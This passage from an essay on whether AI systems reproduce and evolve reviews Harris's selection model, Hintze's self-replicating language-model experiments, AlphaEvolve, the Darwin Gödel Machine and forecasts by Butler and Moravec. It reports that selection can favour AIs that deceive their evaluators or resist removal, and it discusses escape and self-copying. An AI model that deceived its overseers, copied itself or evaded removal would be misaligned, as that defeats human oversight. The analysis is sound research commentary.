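Fitness in this model doesn't have to rise, because a program can design worse successors. The fittest program also doesn't always have the most descendants in the long run. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation A's line is three times as large as B's. After three generations B's line leads by 4 to 3, and after ten by 512 to 3. Harris calls the long-run average factor by which a line multiplies in each generation its "lineage exponent", which is 1 for A and 2 for B.

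His main theorem gives conditions under which fitness does rise to the highest level the programs can reach. Fitness must have an upper limit. Every program must also have at least some fixed chance, η (eta), of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only exact copies of itself.

For example, suppose the limit is 2 and η is 10%. In each generation, the unlocked programs lose at least a tenth of their successors to locked lines, so their numbers can grow at most 1.8-fold. Once a program with a fitness of 1.9 has produced a locked copy, that copy's line grows 1.9-fold per generation and eventually outnumbers all the unlocked programs together. A locked line with a fitness of 1.99 will later overtake the 1.9 line, and so on towards the limit.

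Oddly, the theorem implies that in the long run nearly all the programs are locked, and so have stopped designing anything new. This could happen partly because each program's fitness never changes, whatever its rivals are like. In a real market, people would probably give less computing power to an old program once better ones appeared. Harris also acknowledges that his AIs don't communicate, and don't change how they design successors in response to each other or to people.

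A program can have high fitness without being good for people. Harris finds that if deceiving human evaluators adds to an AI's fitness on top of its real ability, evolution selects for both ability and deception. For example, an AI that scores 7 for ability and 2 for deception would beat an honest one that scores 8 for ability. He also shows that a population can approach the highest possible fitness and still be unsafe if a single bad program is enough to cause a catastrophe.

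Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for flattery, but an objective score can still measure the wrong thing. Hendrycks describes an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game for points. It circled the same three targets, crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the course, yet it outscored agents that raced properly.

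The model bears directly on the argument about domestication, because people in it decide what reproduces, as breeders do, and deception can still evolve. But this result depends on Harris's assumption that deception helps a system reproduce. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to remove that advantage, and the theorem can't show whether they will succeed.

### Butler and Marshall revisited

Butler never properly explained why machines that people breed for usefulness should end up as our masters. Hendrycks argues that competition can favour cunning as well as speed in AI agents because, unlike steam engines, they can deceive their owners or make themselves hard to remove. He also takes up Butler's point about competitive pressure on people, and sees little use in distinguishing artificial from natural selection because a manager who has to match his rivals has little choice. Boudry and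 Friederich object that breeders can select for docility, which is also an objection to Butler's letter.

Marshall's machines varied by accident and found their own fuel. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry connect his account with Butler's by asking how machines under a breeder's control might escape into an open environment. Harris keeps Marshall's idea that machines make their own descendants, but in his version the changes are designed and people control the fuel.

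Some of the disagreements are about words. The machines will behave the same way whether or not we call their development natural selection, or call an AI that takes a clerk's job selfish. Others are factual. Evaluators could plant known faults in AI systems and count how many their colleagues find, which would give a rough value for q. Companies' records could show how much an agent earns by cutting corners, and who loses by it. Whether an AI could escape and keep copying itself is also a factual question, and researchers have begun to test parts of it in the laboratory.

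## Whether language models can reproduce and evolve

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. The simplest way for it to reproduce is to copy the file that contains its weights. It can do this if it runs as an agent, meaning that a program carries out the commands the model writes. Several groups have evaluated whether AI agents can copy themselves. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Arend Hintze (2026) treats the copying of weight files as already demonstrated.

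Hintze argues that a language model that copies itself reproduces without evolving, because computers copy files exactly and every descendant has the same weights as the first model. A dangerous model could still do damage by spreading, but its thousandth copy would start out no better at avoiding detection than its first.

### A genome that trains its offspring

Hintze wanted a way for models to reproduce that sometimes makes mistakes. His models pass on a string of text, the genome, instead of their weights. Like the description in von Neumann's machine, it serves both as instructions to follow and as data to copy. The cycle has four steps:

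1. A surrounding program, which Hintze calls the box, runs the genome as a program. This produces a second program, the trainer.
2. The trainer builds a new model and trains it on the text of the genome until the model can recite it.
3. The box gives the new model the phrase "Let there be life!", and the model responds by writing out the genome, one character at a time.
4. The box takes whatever the model wrote as the next genome and starts again.

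The mutations come from the third step. The model gives every possible next character a probability, and the box draws one at random according to those probabilities. A well-trained model puts nearly all the probability on the right character, so errors are rare but do happen.

The first genome was 1,791 bytes long (a byte is roughly one character) and built a model with about 1.2 million weights. Hintze followed it for three generations and generated 20 offspring in each, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. The error rate was about one in every 5,000 bytes. None of the other 17 offspring could reproduce, because almost any change to a short program breaks it. For example, one saved its new model as "ox.tering.model" instead of "offspring.model", so the box never found it.

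These models reproduced, but none of the mutants did, so the models couldn't show whether mutations are inherited. Hintze therefore added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the program but the model still has to learn and copy. In one offspring, "ever" in a comment became "evs.", and all 20 of its children had the same error, as did all 20 children of one of those children.

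A much larger language model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the genomes and ran the experiments, and Hintze checked its work. He also asked other models to write a genome from a description of the box. Five of nine leading models and two of seven mid-sized models with public weights wrote one that worked for at least two generations. None of the eighteen models he ran on local computers did. The smallest model to succeed had 27 billion weights.

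### What the environment supplied

The box ran every program, carried out the training and sampled the characters. It also set how random the sampling was. Hintze compares this with a virus, which relies on its host cell to do most of the copying. The comparison is fair, and Tierra's programs also needed a computer to run them. The box never inspected a genome or determined what an offspring would be. It also prevented offspring from reading their parents' files, so they couldn't copy the weights.

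The models reproduced autonomously inside their computing environment, though people supplied the hardware and electricity. The term "language model" may be misleading here, because although these models have the same kind of structure as a chatbot, the first ones had learned only to output their own genomes.

### Selection for better copying

The first genome copied itself too accurately to leave much room for improvement, so Hintze started a new population from a deliberately poor replicator. Its genome contains 48 lines that he calls genes, which set things like the model's size and how fast it learns. If a mutation garbles one of these lines, the program skips it instead of crashing, and the settings change a little. Only about 5.5% of this ancestor's offspring were exact copies.

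Each of the 100 organisms in the population was allotted 40 trillion calculations. The ancestor used 15.6 trillion to train its model and another trillion to produce each offspring, so it could have 24. The box pooled all the offspring and drew 100 at random for the next generation without scoring them, so an organism could succeed only by leaving more offspring that worked.

For the first few generations, only about a tenth of the organisms worked. After 16 generations, the share of exact copies had risen from 5.5% to 92%, mainly because of two mutations. Each deleted a line break, which joined two genes into one unreadable line, disabling both. The first mutation made the model slightly larger, and the second made it learn faster.

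| Organism | Training cost (trillion calculations) | Offspring | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| With the first mutation | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| With both mutations | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

All of Lewontin's conditions hold here, and nobody chose the winners. The result is still modest, because Hintze reports only one population, its ancestor was designed to be easy to improve, and both successful mutations worked by breaking something.

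In an earlier version, the box picked parents by how few resources they used to reproduce, without checking whether their offspring worked. A mutant that had destroyed its genes used very few because it barely trained its model. In generation 17 it filled 99 of the 100 places for parents. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

### What happens to traits that nobody selects

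To follow lineages for longer, Hintze kept one organism at a time and had a program pick the best of its tested offspring at each step, selecting for accurate copying that used few resources. This is breeding, because Hintze chose the criterion. One genome also carried a shortened version of Ambrose Bierce's story "Moxon's Master", in which a chess-playing machine kills its inventor. The resources needed for a copy fell more than 20,000-fold, while the story lost its title and some of its words and shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282. As in Tierra, a shorter genome took fewer resources to copy.

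A second lineage carried 100 facts, and its models could answer questions about them. After 300 steps, mutations had altered 26 of the facts, and the model answered 84 of the questions correctly. One line had become "Sporo played at Wimbledon? tennis".

The third lineage's genome included 64 letters that controlled a player in a simple game. The player had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The genome also contained instructions that made these letters vary much more than the rest. Selection on the score alone took the player from 47.5% to a perfect score in 107 steps, or about an hour and a quarter on one graphics processor. But an ordinary program that mutated the 64 letters did about as well, so using a language model gave no advantage in speed. By the end, a mutation had damaged the instructions for varying the letters, so they could no longer produce three of the twelve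 allowed letters.

Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish AI. Hintze's lineages raise a different worry, because their useful traits decayed simply when nothing preserved them. If AI systems reproduced with errors and people selected them only for profit, their good behaviour might decay in the same way, even if bad behaviour brought no advantage.

### Mutation rates that fall to zero

Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so parents that make fewer copying mistakes tend to leave more working offspring. Selection therefore lowers mutation rates. In animals and plants it never reduces them to zero, partly because more accurate copying uses more resources. A language model can copy its weights perfectly using very few resources, and Hintze argues that its evolution may stop for this reason.

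He tested this with models that pass on their weights. Each model writes a program that copies the model's weights, changing a few at random. Copying requires no training, so it takes little computation. The program also contains code that plays the falling-block game, and the score affects how many offspring the model has.

Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, each weight had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, so on average a child differed from its parent in about one of its 10,761 weights. Most populations at this rate died out as damage accumulated. At every rate, the average score of the working models rose only from 50% to between 57% and 60%.

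Twelve populations at the highest rate survived because they stopped mutating. In nearly all of their working models, the same error had put a "#" into the line of the program that alters the weights. The computer ignores the rest of a line after a "#", so these models copied themselves exactly, had no defective children and took over their populations. Hintze then ran 80 more populations in which exact copies could not reproduce, and all 80 died out.

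A frozen lineage could lose to a rival that was still adapting, but no rival in these populations survived long enough to find something better. Hintze tried only a narrow range of designs. He thinks self-copying models are unlikely to evolve in this way, but leaves open whether someone could design one that does. A model whose copying program was harder to break would presumably be more likely to evolve.

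### The cost of teaching a child

Hintze also tried to get a real language model to reproduce. He used Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest available. Its makers trained it on about 36 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), far too much to fit into a genome, so a child has to learn from text that its parent writes. Qwen3-0.6B was too small to write a genome of its own, so Hintze first trained it to recite one.

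The child learned the genome quickly. After about a billion tokens, most of the genomes it wrote worked. It acquired general knowledge much more slowly. Hintze found that after two billion tokens, the child's margin above guessing on seven standard tests was only about a third of the parent's. This training took two days on a rented professional processor or three on a consumer graphics card.

More training would help, but it is unclear how much. One curve fitted to the results levels off at about 41% of the parent's margin, but a straight line, which does not level off, fits just as well. Later generations would probably lose more, because a model that learns from another model's output tends to miss whatever is rare in that output. If each generation recovered a third of its parent's margin, a grandchild would have a ninth of the original model's margin.

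Evolution also needs many copies. Hintze estimates that training 100 children on ten billion tokens each would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. A company with thousands of processors could do it much sooner, but it would have little reason to, since copying the weights costs almost nothing. Hintze considers tiny models, which take little computing power to evolve, a closer danger. He warns that someone could select them for exploiting a security weakness instead of for catching blocks.

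### Language models as a source of mutations

Language models already take part in another kind of evolution, in which they propose changes to programs and a separate process selects which programs survive. The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues explain how it works in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). A user typically supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores programs. AlphaEvolve shows some of the better programs to a language model, which writes altered versions. The evaluator scores these, and the best become parents for the next round.

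The programs vary and inherit most of their parents' code, but they don't copy themselves, and the language model that alters them doesn't reproduce. This is breeding, much like Lipson and Pollack's evolution of robots, except that the changes are informed guesses rather than random. Variety still matters, since Georgiev and colleagues found that runs using only the strongest language models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a weaker one.

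AlphaEvolve, which uses this kind of breeding, matched the best known answer for about 75% of more than 50 open mathematical problems and improved on it for 20%. It also cut the training time of Gemini, the model it runs on, by 1%. By 2026, engineers were regularly using it to design the company's AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). AlphaEvolve thus helps to produce its own successors, but Google's engineers decide what to build and train.

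Choosing the criterion can be the hard part. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem in a few hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions.

It is also unclear how much of the progress in such systems comes from accumulated selection. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four similar systems. Each run lasted 100 rounds, yet the line of descent from the starting program to the best one was typically only four to six steps long. About 30% of the lines of code the language models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the run. Selection evidently contributed, but much of the skill must have been in the language model from the start.

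The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to reproduction, because its programs write their own successors. It is partly named after the Gödel machine, a hypothetical AI that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change would be an improvement. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test. Each agent consists of a language model and the code that controls how the model works, such as which tools it uses. The agent studies its own failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins an archive of possible parents.

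After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks, while the first agent solved 20%. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, much as some routes to EQU in Avida passed through harmful mutations. Progress soon slowed when the researchers had the original agent write all the changes, so agents that had improved at programming apparently also got better at improving their successors.

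People still controlled the selection. The agents could not alter the tests, the rules for choosing parents or the weights of their language model. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the tests leave out something important, such as safety, the process could make the problem worse over successive generations. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), other systems can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. But *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) points out that even the most sophisticated ones still depend on outside tests and criteria designed by people.

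### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hintze describes another way for a model to reproduce, which he did not test. The model could copy its weights, then train the copy a little further on text that it also passes on with changes. He would call this "Lamarckian self-modification" rather than Darwinian evolution. It could still be natural selection under Lewontin's conditions, which allow acquired traits to be inherited.

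People already copy and modify models on a very large scale. On the website Hugging Face, developers publish AI models that others download, train further for their own purposes (called fine-tuning) and publish again. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used the site's records of 1.86 million models to draw family trees. One model from IBM had 146 descendants over several generations, though only two of its 18 children had children of their own. Some other lineages were nearly 40 generations deep.

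Language models need help to reproduce, since a person has to make each new one. To measure inheritance, Laufer and colleagues compared the labels and descriptions that accompany them. Models from the same family were much more alike than models picked at random. Fine-tuned models kept their parent's licence, for example, in about 85% of cases and its listed task in about 77%.

Siblings, however, resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random mutation would make them resemble their parent more. If each child differed from its parent in five random ways, two siblings would usually differ from each other in about ten. The children must therefore have been changing in the same direction.

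Laufer and colleagues call these trends "drifts", though not in the biological sense. Licences became more permissive, sometimes apparently in breach of the parent's licence. Models that listed many languages had descendants that listed fewer, usually including English. The documents describing the models roughly halved in length from parent to child, and many contained automatically generated text.

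The data come from the models' labels, not their weights, so they show little about how the models behave. A developer can change a licence without changing the model, and a description may be short only because it was written in a hurry. The records also leave out any descent that developers didn't report.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that the trends reflect pressure from the market and from developers' habits, such as demand for models that work in English. This is plausible, but a trend from parent to child models isn't evidence of selection on its own. Developers choose which models to build on and decide what to change, and the trends mostly reflect those changes. Researchers could look for selection in the same records, for example by checking whether permissively licensed models have more descendants than equally capable models with restrictive licences.

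## Which predictions held up

Most predictions about machines are vague, which makes them easy to admire in hindsight. Butler wrote that the supremacy of the machines was "simply a question of time" but gave no date, so no event can prove him wrong. He also contradicted himself on whether machines would ever reproduce without people, so either outcome would match something he wrote.

People also tend to remember the predictions that came true. In his 1863 letter, Butler noticed that machines often shrink as they develop, as phones have since done. Hardly anyone quotes his suggestion, in the same paragraph, that watches might drive clocks to extinction. Fiction has imagined even more futures, so some were bound to resemble 2026. The early stories in Taylor and Dorin's survey include Joseph Kelleam's "Rust" (1939), in which the last robots corrode before they can build any more. In John W.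 Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), a machine leaves a planet because the inhabitants have started treating it as a god.

A fairer method is to state each forecast as a claim with an author and a date, and to say what would count for and against it. In the table, a forecast has held if events went roughly as described, and has held in altered form if they did so only in part or by other means. It has failed if its date passed or events went the other way, and it is undecided if its date has not come or nobody has properly tried. Undated forecasts can hardly fail by this standard, though they can still hold. The method also leaves some room for favouritism, because anyone choosing the wording today already knows the results.

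| Claim | Would count for it | Would count against it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than organisms (Butler, 1863) | Abilities multiply within a human lifetime | Machines stand still for generations | Held |
| People depend on machines and can't give them up (Butler, 1863 and 1872) | Losing them would cost many lives, and nobody manages without them | A society drops them and does well | Held in altered form |
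| Machines gain their own reproductive system (Butler, 1863; Marshall, about 1867; Eliot, 1879) | Machines make complete copies without human work | Human work stays necessary | Programs: held in altered form. Hardware: undecided |
| Factories can copy themselves (Moore, 1956; NASA, 1980) | A factory builds another from raw materials | A well-funded attempt fails | Undecided |
| New artificial organisms will evolve as natural ones do (Farmer and Belin, 1990) | Such organisms exist by 2090 | None exist by then | Undecided |
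| Computers will match the brain, at $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030 (Moravec, 1988) | Machines reach the speed, and the intelligence follows | Either one is missing at the date | Speed: held. Intelligence: undecided |
| Intelligence will arise unplanned in the network (Dyson, 1997) | The network becomes intelligent though nobody set out to make it so | Capable AI comes from projects meant to produce it | Failed |
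| Directed search beats blind selection (Turing, 1950) | The best AI comes from calculated changes | It comes from random ones | Held |

### Speed and dependence

Butler's claim about speed was the safest of these, because it was already true when he made it. The comparison is rough, since animals don't improve along a single scale, but the gap is enormous. The human brain took two or three million years to triple in size. *When AI builds itself*, a report by Claude's maker, Anthropic, says that the software tasks Claude models could complete grew from about four minutes' work for a person in March 2024 to 12 hours' work two years later. That is a 180-fold increase. (METR, the nonprofit that devised this measure, counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time.) Biological evolution isn't always slow, though, since bacteria can become resistant to a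 drug within days.

Butler was also right that people would come to depend on machines. Factories make the nitrogen fertiliser used to grow food for roughly half the world's people, so a return to what he called the "primeval condition of the race" would starve billions.

His claim that people can't give machines up is too strong. People can abandon a particular machine when a substitute exists or when few of them need it. Airlines gave up passenger airships in the 1930s and supersonic airliners in 2003, and in both cases other aircraft could do the job. But no country has abandoned machinery as a whole, and none could now do so without a catastrophe.

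### Machines that make machines

Programs have copied themselves since Barricelli's 1953 experiments, and small language models did so in experiments by Hintze. People still supply the computers and electricity, so the Victorian forecast that machines would reproduce has come true for programs only in altered form. No machine made of metal and plastic reproduces without human work.

Machines nevertheless do much of the work of making other machines. Taylor and Dorin point out that other machines probably made every component of a phone or a toaster. In Laurence Manning's story "The Call of the Mech-Men" (1933), alien robots are amused that humans think themselves the masters of their machines while feeding, building and improving them. The joke depends on humans doing all the improving, which they no longer do.

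In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI wrote more than a quarter of the company's new code and that engineers reviewed it. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's software, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Both companies sell AI and reported these shares themselves. The shares are also a better measure of how much code AI writes than of progress. Anthropic says that each of its engineers adds eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

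In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, which rates research and engineering tasks from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4 the AI "leads", doing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude worked at AL3 or above on more than 90% of the work. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude did not reach AL5 in any area measured.

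These figures are also self-reported. Anthropic based them on its own work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, says that evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information" by companies. The other main source of data is tests of what AI can do, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that these may not reflect how much research AI really automates.

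METR provided a partial outside check in November 2026, after studying Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff for 11 weeks. It estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

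The estimate is shaky. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders can't easily check it either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

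Employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. Yet the models were improving only about twice as fast. Either the employees overestimated the help they got, or the work that AI speeds up is not the main limit on progress, and probably both are true.

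On 10 November Anthropic told the American securities regulator that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. The company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier it had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and by the rules used here it is undecided.

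### What people still do

People still choose most of the goals. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored progress from 0%, what the weak supervisor achieved unaided, to 100%, what the strong model achieved when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing, though the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules.

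The physical work depends on people even more. In Zuse's terms, Claude needs a very large frame. AI helps to design chips, but engineers, miners, builders and lorry drivers must turn the designs into working data centres, and others must keep the power on. Anthropic lists chip manufacture and the growth of the electricity grid among the things that could hold AI back. Investors must also keep paying for all this. If they stopped, existing models could still run for a while, but their makers could not afford to train larger ones.

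People also decide what to train and what to release. METR learned that Anthropic had finished training three powerful models between July and October 2026 and was using them only internally, and that it had never released another model from 2022. At the end of November, the company announced a deliberate slowdown. Dima (2026) reports in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* that each new model would get six extra weeks of calibration, meant to anchor it in human values, before large-scale training.

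This delay is evidence against Butler's claim that our servitude has already begun, since servants don't usually set their masters' timetable. But the delay is short and applies only until January, when Anthropic will review it. Dima notes that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart, so even a six-week delay could put a developer behind its rivals. Butler's mill owner faced similar pressure when he had to buy the new loom because his rivals did.

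### Forecasts with dates and prices

Moore's artificial plants and NASA's lunar factory belong to a type that Taylor and Dorin call "maker-replicators", machines that would copy themselves in order to manufacture goods. Designers of such machines usually treat evolution as a danger to prevent. Nobody funded an attempt to build either project, so the technical claim remains untested. This verdict is lenient, because any failed forecast could be excused by a lack of funding. But nobody has paid for the plants in seventy years, which counts against Moore's hope that they would be a good investment.

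The deadline for Farmer and Belin's prediction of artificial organisms is 2090. Their standard is high, since they wrote of organisms able to "reproduce and evolve just as natural organisms do". The programs in Tierra and Avida reproduce and evolve, but they soon stop producing new behavior. The closest candidate so far may be a living bacterium that researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced in 2016. It runs on synthetic DNA with only 473 genes, and it feeds, divides and mutates. But the researchers derived its genome mostly by deleting genes from that of a natural bacterium, so they edited the organism more than they designed it.

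Moravec's 1988 forecasts of computer speed held up well. He predicted that a $10 million computer would perform 10 trillion calculations per second before 2010. Virginia Tech passed that speed in 2003 with a machine built from 1,100 Apple computers for about $5 million. He expected a $1,000 computer to match it by 2030, and a $500 games console did so in 2020. The console reaches that speed only on the simple, repetitive arithmetic of graphics, and it has far too little memory to run a leading AI model. Even so, the forecasts were too cautious by seven and ten years, which are small errors for predictions made in 1988.

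That settles only the question of computer speed. It is not yet known whether a cheap computer will match a person's intelligence by 2030, and Moravec's figure for the brain's computing power was only a rough estimate. He was wrong about how machines would become intelligent. He expected programs to develop roughly as animals had, through robots that acquired one practical ability after another. Instead, language models learned to write essays and software without first learning to see or walk.

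### The route that most of them missed

The most capable AI of 2026 did not come from selection among machines that reproduce. Companies make it by training neural networks, at first mainly on text that people wrote, with a method called gradient descent. The network reads part of a text and gives every possible next word a probability. If it gave the word that really comes next a probability of p, its error is

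−ln p,

which is 0 if p is 1 and grows as p falls. A network that gave the right word a 10% chance has an error of 2.3, and one that gave it a 50% chance has an error of 0.7.

The computer then works out, for every weight in the network, how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly. This number is the weight's gradient. A positive gradient means that raising the weight would make the error worse, so the computer lowers it, and the reverse. It changes all the weights at once by the rule

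new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

and moves on to more text. After trillions of words the network predicts well, and to predict well it has had to pick up grammar, facts and some ability to reason.

The network improves by alteration, as the refitted boat in the harbour did. This requires no population, and the network has no offspring or rivals. Its developers can copy the result perfectly, but its capability comes from the alterations rather than the copying.

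This route won because it takes far less computing than blind mutation. In a network with a million weights, a small random change to all of them typically affects the error only about a thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same size, because the effect shrinks with the square root of the number of weights. Half of such changes make the error worse. A breeder who tested 1,000 mutants and kept the best would get about 0.3% of the improvement of one gradient step, which takes only about as much computing as testing three mutants. Breeders can do better by combining the changes of several good mutants, but the gap widens as networks grow, and the largest have many billions of weights.

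Selection still has an advantage where nobody can calculate a gradient. A program either contains a certain line of code or doesn't, so nobody can increase the line slightly and measure the effect. AlphaEvolve therefore improves programs by selection, using a language model trained by gradient descent to propose the changes.

Turing's forecast that an intelligent experimenter would beat the survival of the fittest, by tracing the cause of a weakness and thinking of a cure, has held. Gradient descent calculates which weights contributed to each error, so it works even though the people who train a learning machine often know little about what goes on inside it, as Turing expected. His plan to start with a mostly blank mind and educate it also describes modern training fairly well.

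Marshall also deserves some credit, because the machine he described in 1867 learned by tightening the bands between its wheels, much as a neural network learns by adjusting the strength of its connections. This part of his paper is closer to today's AI than the part about machines that build their own descendants. Most of the other writers assumed that machines would have to accumulate their abilities over many generations, as animals had. Instead, machines acquired many of their abilities through training on human writing. If Donald Campbell was right that knowledge grows by blind trial and selection, then selection did help to produce modern AI, but it took place among human ideas.

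This partly supports Dyson. Millions of people filled the web with text without intending to educate a machine, and nobody designed the inner workings of the networks that learned from it. But the text sat on the web for years without becoming intelligent. Companies that openly set out to build AI had to train networks on it. The collectives of AI agents that now exist are also planned. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, where the company's monitoring software checked every action before it happened. The software blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month, based on Raj's total of more than a billion decisions.

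Defenders of the evolutionary forecasts can fairly reply that gradient descent explains how a model gets its abilities but not which models survive. Developers train many trial versions, drop most, and build on the ones that do well. Customers then adopt some products and abandon others, and Hugging Face users choose which models to copy and modify. One stage of training also resembles selection. Developers have a model attempt the same problem several times, score the attempts, and adjust the weights to make the successful ones more likely.

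All of this is true, and it supports a weaker form of the forecasts. By Yudkowsky's accounting, picking the best of 1,000 trial versions supplies only about ten bits of information, whereas training sets billions of weights, so selection explains little of what a model can do. Selection may explain more of a model's character. It may take few bits, for example, to specify whether an assistant flatters or corrects its users, so customers who prefer flattery could make assistants flattering within a few product cycles.

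This kind of selection is domestication, and Butler described it in his first letter. Marshall's version, in which machines find their own fuel and nobody chooses between them, has so far happened only in fiction.
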